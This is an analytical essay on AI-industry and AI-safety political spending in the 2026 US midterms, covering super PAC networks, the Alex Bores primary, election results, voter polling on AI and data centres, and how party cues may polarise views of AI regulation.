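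Public First, the main network backed by AI safety advocates, wants binding rules for frontier companies and opposes federal preemption of state laws. Brad Carson leads it with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah. Its Jobs and Democracy committee supports Democrats, and its Defending Our Values committee supports Republicans. Most of its known money comes from Anthropic, which gave $40 million to Public First Action, an affiliated nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. That was half of what the nonprofit had raised, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

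Anthropic stipulated that Public First Action could not spend the company's gift on elections, as Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. Public First Action passed nearly $10 million to one of the network's super PACs in a single reporting period, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Even if none of that came from Anthropic, the company's gift could pay for the nonprofit's other work and free other donors' money for campaigns, which would limit the condition's effect. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own money to the super PACs.

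Anthropic has a business interest too. Critics cited by Citation Needed, Molly White's project on tech money in politics, suggest that the policies Anthropic promotes would benefit the company. Complying with a law that requires safety plans would cost less for a company that already publishes them than for a competitor that doesn't. The network also supports export controls on advanced chips, according to HR NEWS (2026), which would hold back Chinese rivals. However, any American safety law would also bind Anthropic, and the company could have saved its $40 million by staying out of politics.

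The third network consists of two populist committees, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together. Two Democratic operatives founded Guardrails Alliance in June 2026 to oppose Leading the Future, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026). Its backers include AI company employees and two unions, the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors. Guardrails Alliance had less than $400,000 in July. Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign, leads Tomorrow Together with Karthik Ganapathy. Gage writes that this network wants to make it politically damaging to accept AI money and to make Democrats the party that stands up to the industry.

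These backers have their own interests, though mostly not commercial ones. Teachers' unions want to protect their members' work from automation. The AI employees earn their living from the industry they want to restrain, so they may be giving against their financial interest. Gage also lists Democratic donors among the network's funders, and they gain whenever a Republican loses, regardless of the effect on AI policy.

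### The attack on Alex Bores

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first target. Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, had written the RAISE Act and was running for Congress in Manhattan. The district is so Democratic that the real contest was the June primary. The network's first advertisement against him, in December 2025, accused him of empowering "dysfunctional bureaucrats" to regulate AI. It also claimed that groups funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted crypto executive, were backing him. Popular Information says that claim is inaccurate.

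The crypto industry's committees had usually avoided mentioning crypto, but this advertisement openly attacked Bores over AI regulation. He could therefore campaign as the man the AI industry wanted to stop. Public First spent about $15 million defending him, and Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million to defeat him, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Using federal filings, Sledge counts $21.3 million in combined spending by the two networks.

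Bores lost on 23 June, with about 35% of the vote to 39% for Micah Lasher, another Assembly member. HR NEWS lists other reasons for Lasher's victory: endorsements from Governor Kathy Hochul, the former mayor Michael Bloomberg and the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and the $10 million that a committee backed by Bloomberg spent on his behalf. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so Bores's defeat did not give the industry's donors an ally in Congress.

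The attack may have helped Bores. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety, said that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. Calvin credited the backlash with bringing Bores within a few thousand votes of the seat. But Bores's supporters outspent Leading the Future by almost two to one, and their advertisements might explain much of his rise. Polls from the campaign do not resolve the question, because in March each network gave Transformer a poll showing that its own advertisements were working (*Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race*). The effects of the attack and of the money for Bores are also hard to separate, since Public First would have had less reason to spend $15 million on a state legislator whom nobody had attacked.

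Public First also failed. Adam Kovacevich, founder of the technology group Chamber of Progress, told Fortune (2026) that Public First's donors had wanted to be able to say they had elected a champion of AI regulation. They lost the most expensive contest they entered to a candidate whose views on AI safety they could probably have accepted.

Brockman later withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future after strong objections from OpenAI employees, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said in October he would not give again. That month, Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

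It is harder to tell whether the attack silenced other politicians, because a legislator who quietly drops a bill leaves little evidence. Byron Donalds, who won Florida's governorship in November, was not silenced. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements supporting him, and he then publicly supported state AI regulations that its funders opposed. Public First had also run advertisements for him, praising his apparent opposition to federal preemption.

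### What each side spent

Committees that favour more regulation spent $44.4 million on the 2026 congressional elections, and industry-backed committees spent $27.9 million. Gage takes these figures from Transformer's tracker of federal filings up to 6 November. The first figure includes spending by Public First, its allies and the populist committees. Both figures cover the whole campaign, including primaries. Primaries accounted for about 74% of the money spent by 20 October, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*.

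Other counts are higher, partly because federal filings leave out state contests such as the one in Florida. NDTV Profit reports that Public First says it spent more than $63 million and that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. Public First is ahead in both counts, but the size of its lead depends heavily on what each count includes.

These figures do not show that supporters of regulation outspent the industry in politics as a whole. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz contributed $116 million during the campaign, mainly to Republicans, and the Brockmans $50 million. Most of that money did not go through Leading the Future, and some of it may have had little to do with AI. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million, several times as much as all the AI committees together.

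After the Bores race, both main networks became much more cautious. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future ended the campaign with just over $20 million unspent.

### Who won in November

Leading the Future could claim that 41 of its 48 candidates had won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. But most of Leading the Future's winners were in safe seats, and it lost all three of the competitive races it picked in the general election.

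| Network | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Mostly won in safe seats; Jared Moskowitz won a competitive Florida seat after support in the primary | Mostly won in safe seats; Darline Graham, Aaron Flint and Laurie Buckhout lost competitive races |
| Public First | Manny Rutinel, Brian Poindexter, Bob Brooks and Scott Wiener won | Scott Singer, Rhett Marques, Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer lost; Pete Ricketts won |
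| Populist committees (candidates they opposed) | Jimmy Gomez lost | All nine lost |

The table shows that party predicted the results in competitive races better than AI policy did. Safety-backed Democrats mostly won and safety-backed Republicans mostly lost, but industry-backed Republicans also lost their competitive races. In Florida's 25th district, the industry-backed Democrat, Moskowitz, won. Think Big had spent $310,000 on him, while Public First's Republican committee had spent nearly $857,000 supporting Singer in the Republican primary.

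Marques lost in Alabama even though legislators had redrawn the district to favour Republicans and Public First had spent $960,000 on his primary. Voters may never have noticed that these candidates wanted safety rules, so the results don't prove that voters dislike Republicans who do. But the results leave safety advocates with fewer Republican allies in a Congress where most bills need Republican votes. Rutinel and Wiener, by contrast, have direct experience writing state AI laws, in Colorado and California.

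Graham's defeat is the best evidence that the industry's support hurts a candidate, but it does not show that the money weakened her. She was a Republican senator in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024, and Leading the Future's allies spent $4.8 million on her behalf. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Bores said afterwards that allying with the worst parts of the industry was "kryptonite for a campaign". But the groups spent the money in the final weeks, as her once safely Republican seat looked increasingly in danger, so they probably spent it because she was already weak. Andrews also campaigned on protecting children online and keeping phones out of schools.

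Claims that voters rejected technology money in general rely heavily on one race that was mostly about crypto. White found that crypto and AI committees had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of the competitive races called by the morning after the election. More than $64 million of that was crypto money spent against Sherrod Brown, who was running for the Senate again in Ohio. Brown defeated the Republican senator Jon Husted, which made the crypto industry's spending less of a threat to politicians but showed less about AI.

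### Eleven defeated targets

The populist committees said that all 11 of their targets had lost, six of Tomorrow Together's and five of Guardrails Alliance's. Both lists include Husted, so they name ten candidates in total. Nine were Republicans, in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. The committees also chose their targets, and a committee can get a perfect record by opposing vulnerable candidates, just as it can by supporting safe ones.

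The committees' perfect record is less surprising than it looks. If each of the ten candidates had a 90% chance of losing without the committees' intervention, and the races were independent, the chance that all ten would lose anyway is about 35% (0.9^10).

The possibility of a national wave makes it even more likely that all ten targets lose, because a wave would push all the races in the same direction. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a wave, and each target has a 98% chance of losing with a wave and an 82% chance without one. Each target's overall chance of losing is still 90%, but the chance that all ten lose is about 82% with a wave and 14% without one, or about 48% overall.

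These calculations depend on the starting figure, and 90% may be too high. The races of Gomez, Flint and Jay Feely, a Republican in Arizona, were still too close to call the next morning. If those three each had a 50% chance of losing and the other seven each had a 95% chance, all ten would lose only about 9% of the time. The committees may therefore have changed the result of at least one race, most plausibly a close one where they spent a lot. Guardrails Alliance spent more than $1 million each against Flint and Gomez, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

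The defeat of Gomez, a Democratic congressman from California, is the most interesting case because a swing towards his party does not explain it. However, one result doesn't show how much the advertisements mattered compared with voters' other reasons for wanting someone new. A better test would compare the candidates the committees targeted with similar candidates they ignored in similar districts. If the targets did clearly worse, that would be evidence of the committees' influence.

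### A major factor for most, the main issue for almost nobody

Two polls seem to conflict on how much AI mattered to voters. In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, and 65% of those voters chose Democrats. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) concluded from this that data centres were a "top issue" for most voters. But in an October poll by the New York Times and Siena, fewer than 1% of voters named AI and data centres as the most important issue in deciding their vote, according to the Cato Institute. AI and data centres ranked 19th among the issues, as Kovacevich points out in remarks reported by The Blaze.

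The polls asked different questions, so both results can be right. As in the surveys before the election, AI scored higher when voters could rate each issue separately, as in NBC's poll, than when they had to choose one. For example, if 56 out of 100 voters say that AI was a major factor, but all 100 say that the cost of living mattered more, AI scores 56% when voters rate each issue and zero when they choose one.

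The issue rankings in the exit polls support the lower estimate of AI's importance. The Cato Institute reports that AI ranked last in several of NBC's polls, behind issues such as the cost of living and corruption. In a recent Gallup poll, it ranked tenth of 11 issues, ahead of only climate change.

The 65% figure does not show that AI won votes for Democrats either. Someone who decided in the spring to vote Democratic because of prices or the Iran war could still tell a pollster in November that AI was a major factor. CBS News (2026) explains the Democratic victory mainly as a rejection of Trump and a response to the economy. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reports that most Republican voters opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted mostly for Republicans.

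Democrats had a 21-point lead among battleground voters on AI data centres in an exit poll for Climate Power, an environmental campaign group, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). The lead does not show how many of those voters would have voted Republican if not for this issue. Kovacevich argues the opposite, that Democratic candidates for governor who did not support data-centre bans did better than those who did. The two groups ran in different states, so his comparison cannot show what effect the bans had.

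Voters' views on AI development itself are more encouraging for safety advocates. In a CNBC survey reported by UA.News, 52% of registered voters wanted companies to pause development of advanced AI until Congress passed rules, and 32% wanted development to continue. A legislator who votes for safety rules is therefore unlikely to anger most voters, even if few will choose a candidate because of it.

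Politicians may nevertheless act as if AI had decided the election. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to Joe Biden who now works for a progressive advocacy group, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would now fear voters more than pro-AI spending. If they believe the industry's support cost Graham her seat, they will value its offers of help less, even if the national wave was the real cause. Leading the Future can still hope to block a bill, since it needs only enough allies to keep supporters from reaching 60 votes in the Senate. It says it will keep spending through 2028.

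## How party loyalty comes to shape views of AI

In the competitive races of November 2026, candidates' parties predicted the results better than their AI policies did. Party also increasingly predicts what voters think of AI. Republicans were more worried about it than Democrats in 2021, but by June 2026 Democrats were more worried, according to Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026). This is probably partly because Trump embraced the technology and each side reacted to him, but Democrats and Republicans also differ in age, education and occupation. Majorities of both parties still want more regulation.

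### How a leader's position spreads

A party cue is a signal by which a party or its leaders tell supporters which side of an issue is theirs. The political scientist John Zaller gave an influential account of how these cues spread in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). In his account, leaders first take opposing sides on an issue that most people have hardly considered, and news outlets repeat what they say. Supporters who follow the news then accept the message from people they trust and resist the opposing one. People who ignore politics hear neither message, so opinion tends to divide first among the most attentive and committed.

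After that, the position can become a mark of identity. Abandoning it risks a quarrel with friends and family, so people who hold it have a motive to find fault with any evidence against it.

Following a cue can be sensible, since a voter with no time to read a 269-page draft bill can learn something from who supports it. But people also follow cues when they could judge a policy for themselves. For *Party over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen gave students descriptions of welfare programmes. Liberal students supported even a harsh programme if they read that Democrats backed it, and conservative students supported a generous one if they read that Republicans did. Most believed they had judged the programme on its content.

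For *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope told some Republicans that Trump supported a conservative policy and others that he supported a liberal one. Both claims were true because he had taken both sides. On average, the Republicans moved towards whichever position they heard was his. John Bullock found a limit to this loyalty in *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (2011). When he gave people plenty of information about a policy, its content affected their views at least as much as the parties' positions did.

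Leaders of the same party still contradict each other on AI. Republicans hear from Trump that warnings about AI are a hoax, and from Steve Bannon that AI is the most dangerous technology in history. Democrats can follow Bernie Sanders, who wants to halt data centre construction, or Janet Mills, who vetoed a state freeze on it. News coverage may be more divided along partisan lines. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) cites research on facial recognition which found that left-leaning outlets focused more on its risks, while right-leaning ones promoted its security benefits and warned about foreign governments abusing it.

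There is little sign yet that views on AI have become part of people's identity. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys of largely the same people, in February and March and again in June and July. The correlation between people's first and second answers was 0.64 on AI's expected effect on the country and 0.55 on data centres (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship). Some of the difference is ordinary survey noise, but people would probably have answered more consistently if their opinion on AI were part of their identity.

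### The precedent of climate change

Climate change shows how partisan an issue can become. In the late 1990s, roughly half of both Democrats and Republicans told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats said so, compared with about four in ten Republicans.

Part of the partisan division over climate change began in the autumn of 1997, when Bill Clinton's administration campaigned for the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit greenhouse gases. Jon Krosnick and two colleagues surveyed Americans before and after the debate. They reported in 2000 that strong Democrats and strong Republicans had moved apart, even though opinion in the country as a whole had hardly changed.

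Party loyalty may shape voters' views even without a signal from their own leaders. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula argue in *Party Cues in the News* (2021) that Democratic politicians appeared in climate coverage more than sceptical Republicans did, and that Republican voters turned against the science partly in reaction to those Democrats. If they are right, Sanders could make a safety rule less popular among Republicans by supporting it, even if Trump never mentioned it.

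AI differs from climate change in three ways. Fossil-fuel companies and the places that depend on them leaned Republican, so a Republican voter's party loyalty and local economic interests often aligned. On AI they can conflict, because Trump wants data centres and many of the people who would live beside them voted for him. People can also try a chatbot, whereas few Americans in 1997 could see the effects of a warming climate from their homes. Finally, Republicans started out more worried about AI than Democrats and remained so for several years.

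The alliance between right-wing and left-wing critics of AI is another, weaker difference from climate change, because politicians from both parties once supported action on the climate too. In 2008 Newt Gingrich, a former Republican Speaker of the House, made an advertisement with Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic Speaker, calling for such action. John McCain, the Republican candidate for president that year, campaigned on limiting emissions. Within a few years, hardly any leading Republican would have done either.

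### Support for rules

Whether AI is already a partisan issue depends on what pollsters ask. They can ask whether people want AI regulated, whether they dislike it, or whether they trust one party to deal with it, and a person can hold any one of these views without the others.

Support for specific safeguards differs little between the parties. In a national survey of 2,509 adults for Voice of the People's *Common Ground 2026* (2026), Democrats and Republicans were almost equally keen to stop AI weapons from firing on targets without a direct human command. A poll by the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, found a small gap on whether the industry needs guardrails, according to Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party*. Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI* reports that the institute found a larger gap in support for a formal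 government review of the most advanced models before their release, though nearly two-thirds of Republicans still supported it.

The gap grows when the question brings in the government's record. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that, in a survey of 1,330 adults in early 2026, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The center calls this demand for more regulation bipartisan, which is fair in that majorities of both parties share it, but the 24-point difference between them is sizable.

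In that survey, 38% of Republicans said the government had done about the right amount, compared with 13% of Democrats. Trump led that government, so Republicans who approved of him had a reason to give that answer. Only 7% of Republicans said the government had done too much, so very few Republican voters seem to share the tech right's belief that AI already has too many rules.

Naming politicians has a much larger effect. The center also asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat Trump beat in 2024, would have handled AI regulation better than he had.

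| What pollsters asked about | Democrats | Republicans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping AI weapons from firing without a human command (Voice of the People) | 82% in favour | 81% in favour | 1 point |
| Guardrails for the AI industry (Tech.co) | 82% in favour | 77% in favour | 5 points |
| Government review of advanced models before release (Miami Herald) | 76% in favour | 64% in favour | 12 points |
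| Whether the government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 77% agree | 53% agree | 24 points |
| Whether Harris would have regulated AI better than Trump (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 73% say better | 8% say better | 65 points |

The pollsters used different samples and wording, so the order matters more than the exact differences. A question about Harris and Trump also measures what people think of them. Even so, the 65-point partisan difference on AI was the smallest among the eight subjects the center tested, compared with 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy. About a quarter of all respondents thought the two would have done about the same on AI, a larger share than on any other subject.

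Voters had not taken up party positions in the fight over preemption either. Among both Democrats and Republicans, 15% wanted the states to lead on regulating AI. Democrats were somewhat more likely to prefer the federal government, and about a third of all respondents were unsure.

The parties also did not move further apart on regulation during the first half of 2026. By July, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans thought the government had done too little, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center. The change in each party was small enough to be due to chance.

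### Liking for AI and its companies

Feelings about AI itself have changed more. Pew has asked the same question since 2021, and the table shows the share of each party's supporters who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 45% | 45% | 59% | 55% | 50% | 49% |
| Democrats | 31% | 31% | 46% | 46% | 51% | 56% |

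The gap between the parties in concern about AI was twice as large in 2021 as in 2026, but in the opposite direction. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025), published in November 2025, reported that the parties were level that June. Republicans and Democrats were then switching places as the more concerned party, so a single poll from that summer would have wrongly suggested that AI was free of party politics.

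The timing partly fits the idea that people took their cues from Trump. All of the rise in concern about AI among Democrats since 2023 came after the 2024 survey, as he returned to office and sided with the industry. But concern among Republicans had begun to fall by 2024, when Joe Biden was still president. Growing familiarity with chatbots might explain that first fall, but not why Democrats, who use AI at work more often, later became more worried.

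Views changed most among liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans, as Zaller's account would predict. Concern among liberal Democrats rose from 45% in 2023 to 63% in 2026, while concern among conservative Republicans fell by 14 points. Pew Research Center found no significant change among moderates in either party.

Some of the change may come from people switching parties rather than changing their views of AI. Trump gained support among young men in 2024, and young men viewed AI more positively than any other group in Navigator Research's *Poll*. If enough of them began to call themselves Republicans, Republicans as a group would appear less worried about AI even if nobody's views had changed.

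Republicans and Democrats have also grown further apart in their opinions of particular companies. In the Axios Harris poll on corporate reputations, published in May (Axios, 2026), OpenAI scored 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, whereas two years earlier the difference was one point. The gaps also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X. Anthropic was the exception, with a gap of one point and a much better overall reputation than OpenAI. It had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Republicans might well view a company that quarrels with the president less favorably than its competitors. One company is weak evidence, though, and Anthropic's reputation may have other causes.

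Fear of AI escaping control may also have shifted from Republicans to Democrats. Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* reports that in early March, 58% of Republicans and 61% of Trump's MAGA supporters were very or extremely concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans, compared with 52% of all voters. In October, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk that AI would lead to human extinction, according to a poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

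Between the two polls, Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and Sanders introduced his bill to ban superintelligence. The results don't establish that Republicans dropped the fear because Trump dismissed it, since the polls used different questions. A person can expect machines to take control without expecting them to kill everyone, so the two questions might have produced different answers even on the same day. Pollsters would have to repeat the March question to find out whether Republicans' views changed.

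### Trust in a party

Neither party had a clear advantage on AI before the autumn campaign. In an NBC News poll in March, 20% of voters thought Republicans were better at handling AI and 19% chose Democrats, as Newsmax's *Poll* (2026) reports. A third said neither was good at it. The Republican pollster Bill McInturff, whose firm helped conduct the survey, said the issue was "up for grabs". Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers* had found much the same in December 2025, with 23% trusting Democrats on AI and 25% trusting Republicans.

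In April, however, 51% of voters told Fox News that Democrats would handle AI better and 46% chose Republicans. These figures are more than double NBC's from a month earlier, but the two polls are not directly comparable. Nearly everyone in the Fox News poll picked a party, whereas NBC's respondents could say "neither" or "about the same". Offering a "neither" option can lower both parties' figures. Navigator Research's *Who Do Americans Trust* reports that when its questions on healthcare first let people say they trusted neither party, trust fell by eight points for Democrats and six for Republicans.

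As late as September, few Americans told AP that either party had an advantage on AI. Two months later, exit polling for a campaign group found a large Democratic lead on AI data centres among battleground voters. That polling covered a narrower subject and a different group of people, so it does not prove that the campaign gave Democrats an advantage on AI as a whole.

Democrats are keener than Republicans on regulating AI but trust the current government less to do it. In a March 2025 survey that Anderson and Bishop report, 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Democrats had more faith in the European Union. According to Fox News, most MAGA supporters in January 2026 were confident in the federal government's ability to regulate AI, while most voters were not.

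### A politician without a party

Polls can show that opinions have changed but rarely why. Battiston and colleagues ran an experiment in which people read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about AI, attributed to a politician. The experiment is useful here because the politician was invented and belonged to no party. In the optimistic statement, the politician promised policies to promote AI; in the pessimistic one, to protect workers; and in the balanced one, both. Participants had to answer questions about the text correctly before they could continue, so they read it more closely than most people listen to a speech.

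The balanced statement increased demand for political intervention by 4 percentage points, less than the pessimistic statement did, and the optimistic statement reduced it by 2.6 points. The optimistic and pessimistic statements both narrowed the gap between people who had been optimistic about AI beforehand and those who had been pessimistic. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among the pessimists, and the pessimistic statement increased concern about job losses mostly among the optimists.

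A similar pattern appeared in people's choice of petitions. Among those willing to sign one, the optimistic statement increased the share who chose the balanced petition by 3.9 percentage points, and the balanced statement by 6.1. The pessimistic statement had no significant effect on that choice.

Battiston and colleagues use these results to explain why parties had not taken up AI as an issue. Nobody knows who will gain or lose from AI in the long run, so a party cannot tell which voters to court. The public's moderate views offer little to populists, and they do not help mainstream parties either, because a warning about AI does not specifically increase support for the remedies those parties usually offer. Support for regulation and redistribution rose slightly after all three statements, even the optimistic one.

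This was a reasonable explanation of politics in 2024, but it explains less about parties than it seems to. The study measured polarisation by comparing how many people chose the optimistic and pessimistic petitions. A country could score low on that measure even if all its Democrats chose one petition and all its Republicans chose the other. The study did compare how left-wing and right-wing respondents reacted to the statements, and found no significant difference. Party-cue theory would predict that result, since respondents could not tell which side the politician was on.

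Some groups did become more divided after reading a statement, including people over 65, people who were neither working nor studying, and workers whose jobs AI could most affect. That last group will grow if AI spreads to more occupations.

### What made state legislators divide

In December 2021, Jacobson and colleagues sent a survey to 7,355 state legislators. It was completed by 129 offices in 44 states, a response rate of about 2%, so the survey's percentages are rough. The researchers also examined the debates behind AI laws that Idaho, Illinois and Colorado enacted between 2019 and 2022. They identified four things that can divide the parties: how politicians define the problem, which policy tool they choose, who campaigns for and against it, and which existing policy area they attach it to.

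Idaho's law shows the effect of defining a problem differently. It covers software that estimates whether a defendant can safely be released before trial. The original bill required proof that the software was unbiased, and some legislators denied that it was biased. The bill's Republican sponsor then dropped that requirement but kept one for transparency, and the Republican-controlled legislature passed the bill unanimously. By contrast, when Colorado debated racial discrimination by insurers' software in 2021, the vote followed party lines.

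Voters' fears in 2026 followed the same pattern, with the parties far apart on harms they already argued about before AI. The October Pulse of NH poll found that 66% of Democrats but 36% of Republicans saw a high risk that AI would increase economic inequality. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey found that 58% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans expected AI to harm the environment. The figures were much closer on children's safety online (66% and 57%) and personal privacy (74% and 65%). A legislator who presents model testing as a way to restrain billionaires or save energy therefore starts with a wider partisan division than one who presents it as a way to stop hackers, which majorities in both parties consider a high risk.

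Legislators disagreed about how to address AI's problems even when they agreed on what the problems were. In the survey, 67% of Democrats preferred formal government regulation of AI, while most Republicans preferred looser oversight or self-regulation by the industry. In 2019, Illinois passed a law with support from both parties that required employers to tell applicants when AI would assess their video interviews and to get their consent. Two years later, an amendment requiring some employers to report applicants' race drew Republican opposition, though the amendment had no enforcement provisions. Jacobson and colleagues call the earlier agreement a "pseudo-consensus", because Democrats may have seen the mild law as a first step, while Republicans may have seen it as a way to avoid further regulation.

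That finding fits 2026 only partly. Josh Hawley wants compulsory evaluation and Bannon wants government approval, both stronger tools than Republican legislators usually favoured in 2021. But the White House fought Doug Fiefia's bill in Utah, which mainly required companies to publish plans and report incidents. The president's opposition can now make even a mild tool controversial among Republican legislators.

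The witnesses at a hearing can also show politicians which side is theirs. At Colorado's insurance hearings, ten insurance associations opposed the bill or wanted major changes, and 12 civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified. The next year, six academics spoke or submitted evidence in favour of limits on facial recognition, and only two witnesses opposed them. Some Republicans voted for that bill. In Idaho, the trade association for bail insurers helped draft the law because software that got more defendants released without bail threatened its members' business.

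AI developers were badly organised in those years, but they now have Leading the Future and several trade associations. The academics' position has changed too. Geoffrey Hinton is still an eminent scientist, but a Republican who sees him at a briefing that Sanders arranged may take him for one of Sanders's allies. Writers and truck drivers, whose work AI threatens, could fill the role of the bail insurers, but they mostly lobby through unions, which tend to have less influence with Republicans than business associations do.

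The last trigger is the policy area to which politicians attach a bill. Each established area, such as policing or insurance, has its own committees, lobbyists and long-running disputes, and these carry over to any new bill. Jacobson and colleagues call the search for an area where a bill will meet less resistance "subsystem shopping". Colorado's facial-recognition law covered schools as well as the police, so the debate over it was not only about crime.

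AI safety bills can be tied to different political issues. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal tied their testing programme to national security by placing it in the Energy Department, which already handles nuclear secrets. The moratorium that Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed ties approval of AI models to climate policy and union jobs, two issues that have long divided the parties in Congress.

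Local opposition to data centres was less partisan than that bill, but pollsters' findings differ on whether the gap between the parties was growing. A July poll by Politico and the polling firm Public First found that 53% of Harris voters and 33% of Trump voters opposed a data centre within three miles of their home. The Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* reports that hostility had grown faster among Democrats. In surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, however, opposition rose by 15 points among Republicans between March and July, to 54%, and by 12 points among Democrats, to 69%.

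The state laws came before ChatGPT, and the study covered only bills that passed. Party conflict may have blocked other bills for reasons that do not appear in these cases. The study's list of triggers is therefore more useful for spotting where a division might start than for estimating how likely it is.

### Jobs and education

Some differences between Democrats and Republicans do not come from politics. In *The Politics of AI*, Bloom and Makridis (2026) used a large Gallup panel of American workers to study why Democrats use AI at work more than Republicans do. In the first quarter of 2026, 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans said they used it frequently.

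Bloom and Makridis compared people in similar circumstances. In the 2024 and 2025 data, 57% of responses from Democrats came from people with a college degree, compared with 30% of those from Republicans, and AI is most useful in office jobs that require degrees. Accounting for education removed most of the party difference in AI use. When they also compared people in the same occupations and industries, Republicans used AI slightly more than Democrats. The raw figures alone might have suggested that conservatives avoid AI on principle.

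Expected job loss was the exception. Through 2025, about the same share of workers in each party thought that technology or AI was likely to eliminate their job within five years. By the first quarter of 2026, the shares differed by 4.2 percentage points, and the gap remained after Bloom and Makridis accounted for people's education and work. Democrats are presumably more pessimistic, as in other polls. The researchers suggest that beliefs may be starting to diverge faster than people's circumstances.

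Democrats and Republicans differ more in how much they worry about losing work to AI than in whether they expect to lose it. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey from about the same time, 50% of employed Democrats and 32% of employed Republicans were worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. These figures do not account for occupation, and "worried" is a looser word than "likely". People may also find it easier to express a political mood by saying they are worried than by predicting that they will lose their job.

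Material interests could still push the parties apart without any signal from their leaders. Brookings estimated exposure to AI by county and found it concentrated where people do office and information work, mostly in cities, though it cautioned that this reflects where people work, not what they believe. In *AI & Jobs*, Anton Leicht argues that if AI mainly replaces professionals in Democratic cities, Democrats will have to answer anxious voters, while Republicans can treat the losses as other people's problem. He is unsure how much this matters, because anxiety about job loss may not match actual losses.

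If material interest drives the division, accountants should have much the same fears whichever party they support, but if party cues drive it, Democratic and Republican accountants should disagree. The 4.2-point difference is an early sign that party cues are responsible, but it is small, comes from a single quarter and covers only employed people.

### The experiment that is missing

Most of this research was done before national leaders took clear sides on AI safety. Jacobson and colleagues surveyed legislators before ChatGPT, Battiston and colleagues finished just before Trump's second election, and Bloom and Makridis's figures stop in early 2026. Even the second Annenberg survey ended in July, weeks before Sanders announced his ban and Trump answered the calls for a slowdown. The AP and ABC polls were taken during the campaign, but each surveyed people only once. PsyPost's *New research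 warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* describes a study in which attitudes to AI already matched people's political preferences. That match does not show whether party shaped the attitudes or both came from something else, such as education.

No published experiment seems to have tested what happens when people learn that Trump or Sanders supports or opposes a specific AI safety rule. Researchers could easily run one by describing compulsory testing of frontier models to several thousand people, who would be randomly told that Trump opposes it, that Sanders supports it, that Hawley and Blumenthal wrote it together, or nothing about its backers. Answers from the last group would show how far apart Republicans and Democrats are on the rule itself. If Republican support fell sharply only among people told about Sanders, Merkley and Stecula's account of climate change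 would apply to AI too. If Republican support did not fall among people told about Hawley and Blumenthal, safety advocates would know that it is worth making some concessions to get sponsors from both parties.

Trump signed an order in June that asks companies to submit models for voluntary testing, and in September he wrote that a strong president was the only guardrail AI needed. Another version of the experiment could truthfully attribute either position to him, as Barber and Pope did with other policies, to see whether Republicans agree with him in both cases. Researchers could also include some detail about how testing works, to find out whether Bullock's result holds for a subject that few voters know well.

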